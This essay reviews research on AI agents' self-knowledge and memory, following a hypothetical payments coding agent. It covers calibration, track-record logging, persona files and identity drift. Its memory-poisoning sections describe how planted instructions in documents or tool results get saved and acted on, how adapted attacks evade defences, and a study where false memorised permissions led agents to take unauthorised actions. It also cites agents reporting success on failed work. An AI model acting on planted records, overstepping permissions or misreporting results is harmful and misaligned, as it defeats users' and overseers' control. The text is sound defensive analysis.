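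The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which was reasonable, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. The models that used reasoning did no better than the others. The newest ones were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may have improved. Still, if the coding agent writes a note at the end of a long and unsuccessful session, its judgement of the result may be worse than it was at the start.

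### The case for privileged access

The best-known evidence that models have privileged access comes from Binder and colleagues (2024). According to Blandfort and Pawar, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses and took the models' success as a sign of privileged access. In this kind of training, a model sees a prompt and predicts, for example, the second word of its answer.

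Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with 30,000 examples and four models, and got similar improvements. On kinds of prompts left out of the training, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a Qwen3 model's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the training hardly changed how well the models described their general behaviour. The correlation between Llama's self-descriptions and its behaviour was +0.18 before the training and +0.19 after.

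They hypothesize that when a model reads a prompt, its computation already contains information about the answer it is about to give, and training can teach it to report that information. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single computation, so the model can't learn to report it this way. They haven't tested this hypothesis inside a model. If it's right, the coding agent could be good at predicting its reply to a particular message but not how often its migrations run late.

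In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported evidence that models can introspect on their activations (the numbers they compute while processing text) and that more capable models do this better. Blandfort and Pawar found no such trend in how well models describe their behaviour across situations. The two findings are compatible because detecting something about one's current computation is a different task from knowing one's average behaviour.

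Work from 2026 has made researchers more cautious about apparent self-knowledge. Kim and Moon cite Moran and Whiting (2026), who found that how hard a question is for all models drives a language model's confidence. They also cite Ashuach and others (2026), who found that other models share much of the information that a model's internal activity carries about whether its answer is correct. A model's lower confidence on hard questions may therefore reflect only the questions' general difficulty, rather than knowledge of its own abilities.

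Kim and Moon's experiments provide some of the better evidence that a model has information particular to itself. They averaged the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in its answers to five questions of each kind, without telling the model which answers were right. They then compared these averages with how much better or worse the model did on each task than other models' results would suggest. This comparison removes difficulty that all models share, so a positive correlation means the averages carry information about the particular model.

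| Signal | Average for open models | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the model predicted in words | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Probability of its answers, five questions per task | +0.26 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Probability of its answers, all questions | +0.36 | +0.78 | +0.49 |

Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of about zero, so the signal didn't come from the questions. Kim and Moon also asked the open models, right after each answer, how likely it was to be correct. The correlation was only +0.13, so the models had information about their weaknesses that they mostly didn't state.

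This counts as privileged access if an observer has only the text of the answers. But some developers return the probabilities to the customer's software, as OpenAI does for these two models. The software can then store them and may use them better than the model does, because the software doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. The coding agent could log the average probability of its answers alongside each result, though nobody in these studies tested whether that helps with long programming jobs.

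### When learning from the record changes the behaviour

A developer could also train a model on its own record so that it no longer has to look the record up. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much each of four models tended to say yes regardless of the question, across many topics, and then trained each model on its own results. Every model became much better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed the tendency. It moved by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 and by 0.04 to 0.12 in the other three.

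So the trained Llama's description of itself partly fit the model as it was before training. Measuring its behaviour again and retraining it might bring the description closer to the behaviour, but each round could change the behaviour again. The training also didn't make the models better at predicting most of the other behaviours in the study.

A record in the context does not change the model's weights, but it can change what the agent does. If the coding agent reads that its estimates are too short, it will probably give longer ones, and the old figures will no longer describe its current estimates. Correcting the estimates is the purpose of the record, but the log then has to show which ones the agent had already corrected.

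### A log that would correct time estimates

In the experiments with histories and marked answers, researchers supplied relevant records with reliable results. The coding agent has to retrieve records from its own store, where 14 of the 40 migrations have no figures, and its searches tend to favour migrations that took a long time. None of the three studies tested time estimates, either. But they suggest which information the agent needs, and some invented figures illustrate how it could use that information.

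The true share of overruns could be anywhere from 28% (11 out of 40), if none of the 14 migrations with missing figures overran, to 63% (25 out of 40), if all of them did. The agent might well have skipped the figures in its worst sessions, when it ran out of context or had to deal with lost data. Recording the times automatically would avoid this problem for future migrations.

Counting overruns also isn't enough to correct an estimate, because the count doesn't include how long they were. Suppose each of the 11 late migrations took twice as long as the agent estimated, and each of the other 15 took 90% of the estimate. The median migration then finished slightly early, but the average one took

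$$\frac{15 \times 0.9 + 11 \times 2}{26} \approx 1.37$$

times the estimate. The agent can truthfully answer that it doesn't usually underestimate migrations. Yet someone planning a year of similar migrations should add 37% to its estimates, and someone who needs a deadline that holds four times out of five should double them.

The agent also needs to know which migrations tend to overrun. Suppose 10 of the 26 involved more than a million rows, and 8 of those overran, compared with 3 of the 16 smaller ones. A correction of 37% would then be too large for most small migrations and too small for most large ones. A program can find this difference if the log includes the number of rows. But with only 10 large migrations, their true overrun rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%.

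For Priya's migration, a useful entry might look like this, assuming that the tables had three million rows:

| What to log | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before starting | 2 hours | Keeps later confidence from changing it |
| Estimate given to the team | 2 hours, no correction | Shows whether the log had already influenced it |
| Time worked, from the system clock | 5 hours | Gives the size of the error |
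| Time spent waiting for people | None | Separates slow work from slow access |
| Type and size | New database, 3 million rows | Makes it possible to compare similar jobs |
| Result of a check outside the agent | 300 rows missing, then restored | Marks the outcome |
| Model version | The one that made the estimate | Separates the results of the old and new models |

The recorded outcome should come from a test or a row count, since an agent may report success when it has failed, as happened in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The agent should also log migrations it declined or abandoned. If an engineer later finishes one of them, the time it took would show whether the agent was right to refuse.

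The agent should log both its original estimate and its corrected one, because the corrected estimate alone won't show that a correction was needed. Suppose the agent first thinks a large migration will take two hours, checks its record and tells the team four. The migration takes four hours. A log with only the four-hour estimate shows no error, and after enough entries like this the agent may conclude that it no longer needs to correct its estimates and go back to promising two hours.

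When an agent has few records of a certain kind, it should combine them with broader evidence. Kim and Moon calculated how far off predictions would be if they combined the accuracy in a model's record with other models' average accuracy, relying more on the average when the record was short. With two questions in the record, the error was 7.5 points, compared with 25.4 for the record alone. With 15 questions, it was 5.8, compared with 8.7.

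The coding agent could do something similar when it starts moving data to a new provider. If its first two migrations there both overrun, the record alone gives a rate of 100%. Treating the agent's overall rate of 42% as if it were worth ten more migrations gives

$$\frac{2 + 10 \times 0.42}{2 + 10} \approx 0.52$$

The choice of ten is a judgement, and the company could adjust it once it has enough migrations to see which value predicts best.

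A program should do these calculations and put the result in the agent's context before the agent makes an estimate. One line would be enough, such as "Over a million rows: 8 of 10 overran, median twice the estimate". Because the vision-language models often predicted a higher accuracy than their record supported, the scaffold could also correct the agent's estimate and show the team both the original and the corrected numbers.

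## Telling one's own memories from inherited, mistaken and planted ones

A line such as "Over a million rows: 8 of 10 overran" is only useful if the ten migrations are the agent's own, and the model can't tell from the line whether they are. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that any language model could receive another model's conversation history and act as if it had been the model in that conversation.

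When Claude opens a memory file, the developer's software returns the contents as plain text with line numbers. Anthropic's format has no field for the author. Notes written by the model, written by its predecessor or planted by an outsider can all begin with "I", and they look alike unless the software labels them.

### Notes from an earlier model

Anthropic's memory tool works with every Claude model since Claude 4, and a new conversation continues from the same memories whenever the developer's software gives it the same memory store. A company can therefore switch models without changing its notes, as the payments company did in the ninth month.

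For many notes the switch makes no difference. The payments team still expects the rollback script, and *settlement* was still called *ledger-sync* until last spring. But a note about the model's own abilities may stop being true on the day of the switch. Suppose the older model wrote "I can't read the architecture diagrams, so ask Priya to describe them", and the newer model reads images well. If it trusts the note, it will keep asking Priya and never try a diagram itself, so it won't find out that the note is wrong. A note can also overstate what the newer model can do, since a newer model is sometimes worse at a task, as Claude Opus 4.7 was on the long-context test where Opus 4.6 had done well.

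A model probably won't notice the mismatch by itself, since Kim and Moon found that models also rely on another model's record when told it is their own.

An inherited track record can also hide a change. Suppose the older model carried out 18 of the 26 migrations with figures and 10 of them overran, while the newer model carried out 8 and only 1 overran. The combined overrun rate of 42% describes neither model. The newer one may be better at estimating, though a difference this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in 20 if the two were equally good. Logging the model version keeps the two sets of results separate. The new model can also retest any claim about ability that is easy to check, for example by reading one diagram to find out whether it can read diagrams.

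### True facts about the wrong person or time

A memory can also be wrong because the system attached a true fact to the wrong person. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* gave examples from consumer chatbots in 2026. A parent asks about symptoms of ADHD in a child, and weeks later the chatbot adapts its productivity advice as if the parent had attention problems. On a shared account, one person's work on a résumé leads to career advice for somebody else. Google described a hypothetical user who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Its system infers that he loves golf, but he is there for his son.

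Other facts are about the right person but out of date. A user who was training for a marathon tears a knee ligament and never mentions it, so the chatbot keeps suggesting meals for a very active person. Several of these cases are hypothetical, and the article doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen.

The coding agent could make the same mistakes about itself. If a note reads "Deleted the staging table by accident" and doesn't name anyone, the agent may report Priya's mistake as its own. Writing "Priya deleted the staging table on 3 May" takes a few more tokens and prevents this.

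Notes about permission are more dangerous. Suppose Priya allowed the agent to turn off the consistency check for one session on a test database, but the note reads only "Approved to turn off the consistency check". *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studied memories like this in procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks. The system itself wrote the false permissions into memory, without any attacker. When a memory recorded permission that nobody had given, the agent took an unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replayed the same requests with the memory corrected, the agent did so in one of 390 trials.

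Only the memory changed between the two runs, so the model was acting reasonably on the evidence it had. Training it to respect permissions more carefully wouldn't help much, since it believed it had permission.

### Whether a model can recognise its own writing

If models could reliably recognise their own text, an agent could check without labels whether it had written a note. Early results were encouraging. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) recounts that Panickssery and others found in 2024 that several models, including the small Llama 2 7B, could identify summaries they had written without training for the task. Laine and others got similar results from larger models with text continuations instead of summaries, though success varied with the prompt.

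In a later, less encouraging test, *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always saying no if ten models had each written a tenth of the texts. They rarely said yes, and they did worse on longer texts. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did about as well as random guessing.

These tests measure whether a model recognises its own style. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a model continues a passage from its first 128 characters, then sees its continuation alongside the original human one and has to say which one it wrote. The paper calls this "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model has no memory of writing the text. An agent that opens one of its old notes may likewise have no memory of writing it.

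There is better evidence that models recognise their own text during a conversation. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident about one. Entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they read text from elsewhere. Each of five large models had its lowest entropy on its own writing, but the effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion weights. This kind of recognition affects a model's predictions without the model reporting it.

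G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the start of its answer. On five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the model's stored internal representation of the question with one that matched the inserted text, the probability fell to 0.16 on one topic and below 0.01 on the other four. So the model seems to have compared the answer with a plan it had formed while reading the question.

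In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". He then asked the models whether they had meant to say it. They usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, this time adding the internal pattern for the forced word to the model's activations while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced word, or adding the pattern for an unrelated word, had no such effect. So the model was checking what it had been about to say, as well as rereading the conversation.

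Within a conversation, a model has some privileged access to whether it chose its own words, but that access depends on activations from earlier in the same conversation, which aren't saved with a note from last month. G. and Lindsey also didn't test contexts that mix a model's own text with tool outputs and retrieved documents, which is what an agent usually reads, and the models they tested were well behind the leading ones. For now, a label from the scaffold is much better evidence of who wrote a note than the model's own answer.

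### Planted records

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful records in an agent's store so that it later acts on them. For this to work, the system must store the record, a later session must retrieve it, and the model must act on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports how often the system stores a planted record and how often a stored record influences a later session. The second rate covers only stored records, so multiplying the two gives the attack's overall success rate.

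Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies because the studies assume different attackers. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumed that the attacker could put records directly into the store. It tested three agents, and according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the records poisoned.

The attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), known as MINJA, needed no such access. The attacker was an ordinary user whose queries left records that affected other users of the same agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports MINJA's success rates as over 95% for storing the records and over 70% for changing the agent's behaviour on most datasets, but notes that the tests mostly used idealised conditions. Giving each customer a separate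 memory store would block this route between customers.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a more realistic attacker, who controls only a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker can't see the memory store and isn't present in later conversations. The table covers planted memories meant to change what an agent does, such as how it handles files. The models themselves used a tool to save memories, and the later request was on a related topic.

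| Model | Planted memory stored | Stored memory retrieved | Retrieved memory acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly refused to save these memories, but it usually acted on one that was already stored and came up in a search. Planting a false preference or belief in its memory was much easier and worked 64.2% of the time. Across all the steps, from saving a memory to acting on it, attacks aimed at actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related, and in no more than 5% when it wasn't.

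The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them planted the memory on each site. They chose attacks that had already worked in the main experiment, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

In the experiments in the table, the model wrote the planted memory itself after reading the document. An agent that recognised its own writing perfectly would correctly conclude that the note was its own, but it would still have to identify where the note's content came from.

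How often a planted instruction works also depends on the memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one harmful instruction to a tool result in an agent's first session and followed the agent through a series of later tasks. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. With instructions adapted to each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted on 9% of later tasks with Graphiti and 46% with Letta. Graphiti stored the instruction in every run but retrieved it for only 31% of later tasks, because its searches return short facts about relationships instead of the full record.

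The planted content also spread. When the agent followed the instruction, the memory system recorded what the agent had done, and later sessions could retrieve that record too. With the A-MEM system, 63% of the retrievals that contained planted content included one of these later copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement. By then, the agent's store contains accurate records of its own past behaviour that reinforce the attacker's instruction.

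A store with a long, harmless history was harder to poison. In a version of the experiment with tasks from four kinds of work, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary sessions into memory. The attack then affected between 0% of later tasks with Letta and 5.3% with a system called Memora, and the share was lower than without the history for every system. But the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora. With three of the five systems, poisoning also made the agent worse at recalling the harmless history.

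### Checks before writing

A developer can try to stop bad records from getting into the store. Pulipaka and colleagues told the models that instructions in documents were not a reason to save memories, and used an automatic method to improve the wording. For planted preferences and beliefs, GPT-5.5's storage rate fell from 99.8% to 1.2%, and all the models still saved what users directly asked them to. An attack adapted to the defence raised the rate to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, but the rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

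Screening a record's wording works only if something in the wording is suspicious. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted plain false statements, such as that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. These made up 1.2% of the store and lowered accuracy on LongMemEval from 85% to 30%. The screening software caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test but let through all 360 false statements. Detecting that 15 was wrong would require knowing the actual number of playlists.

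Detectors that watch what an agent does can instead raise false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a warning sign based on whether the agent saves a memory before sending something, and 66.7% of harmless runs triggered it.

Stricter evidence requirements also keep out good memories. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi (2026) tested a system that checks whether several pieces of evidence for a memory really come from the same source. On 120 candidate memories from real agent records, the rate of false memories was 37.1% when only source and scope were checked, and the system cut it to 3.2%. But the review burden was 69%, and the system directly saved only 45% of the memories it should have. On held-out candidates, the false memory rate was 11.1%. Such a strict check might be acceptable for permissions, where one false record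 can do a lot of damage, but it would lose too much of an ordinary work log.

### Checks before use

Another approach is to store the record but reduce its weight depending on where it came from. Karunanidhi's system treats user messages as trusted, and tool outputs, web pages and records from other agents as untrusted. *MemPoison* (2026) gives some support for this division. Across ten agents, records that came through tools or other agents consistently did more damage than those through the user.

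Karunanidhi's software scores each record by adding its similarity to the question and its level of trust, each multiplied by a weight. An untrusted record outranks a trusted one if

$$s_{\text{untrusted}} - s_{\text{trusted}} > \frac{\text{penalty for being untrusted}}{\text{weight on similarity}}$$

where *s* is similarity. With the original settings, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity because they resembled the questions, so they still came out ahead, and the defence was no better than none. Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245, with a weight on similarity of 0.45. An untrusted record now had to be about 0.54 more similar than a trusted one, which few useful records are.

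When most of the untrusted records were harmless and the answers were in trusted ones, this raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. When the true answers came from untrusted sources, the search returned none of the relevant records for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi's company makes the system, so he had little reason to exaggerate these failures. He proposes reserving a limited number of places in the results for untrusted records, but hasn't built this.

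*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested agents on small devices and found that taking a record's origin into account cut the success rate of poisoning between agents from about 64% to 3% without lowering their accuracy on tasks. The protection weakened when an attacker could forge the origin.

A system also shouldn't raise its trust in a record because it sounds convincing. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that a confidently worded false record can earn a high score when software judges trust by content. It therefore uses the lower of two scores:

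$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{trust in the content})$$

This rule fails if the agent summarises an untrusted web page and the system treats the summary as the agent's own trusted note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as laundering authority. To prevent it, the system has to give the summary the same low score as the web page.

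*MemLineage* (2026) records which earlier entries each memory came from and signs the entry together with its trust label. It checks this ancestry when the agent is about to take a sensitive action. The agent can still read a doubtful note and use it in an answer, but can't use it to justify deleting a table. In the paper's simulations, this stopped attacks as effectively as blocking memory more broadly, and it lost less harmless information.

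The best evidence that the coding agent lost 300 rows is a row count from the company's database. Because a row count is a tool output, it would rank below the agent's own statement that the migration went well under Karunanidhi's rules. The company could avoid this by giving its own tests and databases a higher trust level than web pages.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) labels each memory with the agent that created it, how it arrived, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. The payments company's labels would also need the model version, the person or agent the note is about, and the scope of any permission. The scaffold should write these labels, because a model that has just read a planted instruction could write a false one.

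## Stored self-descriptions and how they change behaviour

Besides records of what the agent did, its store may contain text that tells the model who it is and how to act, such as "You are the payments team's coding agent, and you ask before turning off a safety check." Developers put text like this in a self-description file, which the scaffold loads into the model's context and the agent can sometimes edit.

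A line in such a file can become true because the model reads it. "You are cautious" could be false when somebody writes it and true from the next session on, once the model starts following it. The agent's later behaviour can't change whether the count of 11 overruns in 26 migrations is correct. The file therefore gives the agent self-knowledge only where the agent's behaviour matches the text.

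### What goes into the file

MemGPT, a 2023 system, had an early form of stored self-description. It reserved a small block of the context for facts about the user and the agent's persona, and the model could rewrite this block by calling functions.

Newer systems often use ordinary files. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) presents soul.py, an open-source program that uses two files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, values, limits and way of communicating. MEMORY.md is a chronological log that the software adds to after every exchange. People can read both files, edit them and track the changes. Agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for always-on personal assistants, also have persona files.

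The payments company might write these six lines for its coding agent:

| Fact | Line in the file |
|---|---|
| Name | You are called Tally |
| Role | You maintain the payments services |
| Constraint | Ask a service's owner before turning off its consistency check |
| Authority | Priya owns *settlement* |
| Record-keeping | Start every commitment in your notes with "PROMISE:" |
| Ability | You tend to underestimate migrations of over a million rows |

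Some of these lines are useful only together. If a designer asks the agent to turn off the consistency check on *settlement*, the agent needs to know both that it must ask the owner and that the owner is Priya.

The line about migrations is a factual claim that could go out of date, so a program should recalculate it from the track record each time.

### Facts that appear separately or together

The scaffold could keep these six facts in the general store and search for them when they seem relevant. Perrier and Bennett (2026) explain in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* how this can fail even if every fact is easy to find.

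They describe an agent's run as a series of states, one for each small step, such as a model call or a search. They then break the agent's identity into *k* conditions, $g_1$ to $g_k$, that software can check, such as whether the agent's name is in the context. For a window *W* of consecutive steps, they define two ways in which the identity can be present:

$$\text{Occur}(W):\ \text{for every } i \text{ there is a step } u \in W \text{ at which } g_i \text{ is active}$$

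$$\text{CoInst}(W):\ \text{there is a step } u \in W \text{ at which } g_1, \dots, g_k \text{ are all active}$$

"CoInst" is short for co-instantiation. In Perrier and Bennett's example, the window has three steps, with only the agent's name active at the first, only its role at the second, and only its constraint at the third. Each fact occurs, so the agent satisfies Occur, but the three are never active at the same step. Someone who asked about each fact in turn could get three correct answers from an agent that never had the facts together when it acted.

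CoInst implies Occur, because if all the facts are active at one step, then each is active at some step. The reverse is false. If one fact is active only at the first of two steps and another only at the second, Occur holds but CoInst does not. An agent that keeps alternating like this satisfies Occur in every two-step window, yet fails every task that requires it to apply both facts at once.

The paper is inconsistent about whether an unretrieved memory counts as active. Definition 2.4 counts a memory condition as active if the required entry exists in the store, but in Example 2.5, privacy information that is only in the store is not active. The example's version makes more sense here, since an entry can't affect the model's output until it reaches the context.

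Suppose a search retrieves each of Tally's six facts with a probability of 0.9 at every step, independently of the others. The chance that all six are present at a given step is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

Over three steps, the same search looks much better:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| All six facts appear at least once in the three steps | 99.4% |
| All six appear together at one or more of the three steps | 90% |
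| All six appear together at the step where the agent acts | 53% |

The middle row shows that even CoInst can be too weak, because it can be met when the facts are present together one step before the agent acts but not when it acts. For a decision such as turning off the consistency check, the window should contain only the step when the agent acts, which Perrier and Bennett's definitions allow.

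Real searches don't retrieve facts independently. A query about the consistency check would probably find the constraint but might usually miss the line about who owns *settlement*. Putting all six lines in one file solves much of the problem, because the scaffold then loads all of them or none. The file above takes only about 100 tokens, so there is little reason to search for each line separately.

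Perrier and Bennett also prove that adding retrieval can make joint presence less common. If the context is nearly full, long retrieved passages may push part of the identity text out or reduce its influence. This is unlikely with a description of six short lines in a million-token window, but it might happen with a small window or a very long description.

These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how often real agents have this problem. It proposes that developers log which facts are active at every step and report the share of windows that meet each definition. Logging would also help with a different failure the paper describes, in which an agent tells a user who asks about privacy that it never stores personal data, even though its memory software is writing every conversation to disk. This self-description is consistent but false, and people can discover that only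 by checking the software.

A model may also fail to apply facts even when they are all in its context. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, gives the invented example of a user with favism, a condition that makes some drugs dangerous. The assistant has this in its memory but suggests aspirin. The user objects and mentions the condition again, and the assistant then suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries a similar risk. Natangelo argues that an agent remains the same conversational partner only if its memory, goals, self-correction, style and role all stay coherent over time. The paper sets out what to test but reports no measurements.

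### An agent that lost its persona

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a real case in which an agent kept its history but lost its self-description. The agent, called Paul, ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automatic checks called heartbeats, its user greeted it on the chat service Discord. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't send messages there.

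The failure came from the software, which added the persona to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had crowded out the persona, but when he kept the persona in the system prompt, the agent behaved normally in all 46 attempts to reproduce the failure.

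He then compared the two arrangements. None of 20 sessions failed when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it was there only on the first turn. A single heartbeat was enough to cause a failure. But when the agent had just had a conversation with someone that was full of details about Paul, it continued as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the persona in the system prompt. Putting the persona back fixed the problem in 10 out of 10 sessions.

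Some agents had lost the persona without any obvious sign. When the greeting didn't mention Paul by name, none of ten agents treated Paul as a third party, yet all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked who they were. In another test, agents had gone back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, and Fraile Navarro asked them, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona in the system prompt. These counts use categories he revised after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave nearly the same result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

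"I'm Claude" is a correct answer to a question about the model, but the agent had lost its role, and a role often comes with rules. If the scaffold resumed Tally's session without its file, the agent could still see from the conversation that it was working on *settlement*, and it might continue competently without knowing the rule about asking Priya. The experiments used one model and didn't test rules like this, so we don't know how often that would happen.

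The results also add to Perrier and Bennett's definitions, because the position of the information about Paul in the context mattered. That information was present throughout, so a check for the agent's name anywhere in the context would have missed the failure, while a check for the persona in the system prompt would have caught it. OpenClaw now reloads the persona on every turn by default.

### When the agent edits its own description

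If the scaffold loads a file on every turn, changing that file can affect everything the agent does next. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares such a file to a constitution. It contrasts an agent, which may act differently in its next reply after rewriting its own description, with people, who can describe themselves as decisive without becoming more decisive.

Mistakes in the self-description file also spread further. If the agent writes "I can't read diagrams" there, the claim affects every session, whereas in an ordinary note it would affect only the sessions that retrieve it. This also makes the file an attractive target for the planted text discussed earlier.

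Restoring an earlier version of the file takes seconds, and Tallam tested whether this also restores the agent's behaviour. The agent was GPT-4.1-mini, and its original description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. The edited description told it to be concise and decisive and to leave out most caveats. While the edited description was in place, the agent talked with users who asked for speed, and it decided which conversations to save as memories. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

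The agent then answered five workplace questions, such as whether to release a fix after only a quick test. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7. The trait score below measures how well the answers fitted the edited, decisive style.

| Description | Memories | Trait score | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
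| Edited | Saved under the edit | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Saved under the edit | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures how much of the change survived with a ratio:

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

About two-thirds of the shift remained after he restored the description. He concludes that the memories preserved the edited identity, and that restoring a visible file may not fully reverse the change in the agent's behaviour.

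The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one small model, five questions and another model's judgement. The result also has a simpler explanation. The users in the saved conversations had asked for quick answers with few caveats, and one had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An assistant that follows its users' stated preferences would give quicker answers whatever its description had once been.

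The model keeps nothing between calls, so the restored agent had only the original description and the memories to work from. The edit could still influence it only through which memories the agent had saved and how it had worded them. Tallam's experiment can't measure that influence because it has no second agent that had the same conversations but never had the edited description. If such an agent also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect, and the whole shift would come from what the users asked for.

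A later version of the paper adds a ten-question pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The pilot replaced the users' preferences with 50 neutral questions and answers about software. Tallam compared embeddings, rather than using a model as judge, to measure how far each answer was from the one the agent gave with its original description and no memories. On average, the restored agents' answers were still about 80% as far from that baseline as the edited agents' answers were.

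This pilot can't show that an edit persists, either. Tallam wrote the 50 items in advance, so they would have been the same even if nobody had edited the description. The restored agent had its original description and 50 short technical answers in its context. GPT-4o-mini's replies shrank from an average of 1,580 characters to 575, so it may have been imitating the length of those answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of memories from that of any change to the context, and he has planned a larger study.

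The mechanism he proposes is still plausible. Suppose the coding agent spends three months with a description that tells it to act without asking, and its notes from that time include "Turned off the check to save time, no problems". When the company restores the old description, the agent will again be told to ask first, but it will also read notes showing that it succeeded without asking. Xu and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat procedures from their history, so whoever restores the description should also review the notes written while the edit was in place.

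### Tracking descriptions over time

Researchers use "identity drift" to mean either a change in the text an agent uses to describe itself or a change in how the agent behaves. Either can change without the other. For instance, when a company replaces the model, the agent's behaviour can change while the text stays the same.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tracked how agents' stored self-descriptions changed. They put 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where agents die if they run out of water. Each character had a "soul file" listing its values, personality, goals and moral boundaries (things it would not do). One copy of the file was fixed, and the agent could revise a second copy when it reflected on its memories. Reflection happened once the importance scores of its new memories added up to a set threshold. The software also saved the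 current description at fixed times, whether or not the agent had changed it.

Across nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, of which 27 (24%) were about deceiving themselves. One character, Seraveth, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In one run, a character called Hale revised its description five times without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

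Ng and colleagues don't treat the new boundaries as evidence of self-knowledge, even though the agents appear to know themselves and the record does show that Hale never traded. The reflection prompt showed each agent its original and current descriptions, with a question about whether it had changed, which invites this kind of admission. The study also didn't test whether agents behaved differently after writing that they would stop making excuses. The simulation recorded every action, so a later study could check.

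A second experiment varied the threshold for reflection, with one run of 40 steps at each setting:

| Threshold | Agents that revised their description | Average step of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

Only 8 of the 75 descriptions changed. More frequent reflection produced more revisions, but there were too few revisions to show whether it also affected their content. Many agents died before they could reflect, so the revisions come disproportionately from agents that survived longer. Some of the apparent drift also came from how the researchers counted. In one run, seven characters written as ruthless gained a net nine boundaries. After Ng and colleagues merged paraphrases and excluded statements about the self, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was one.

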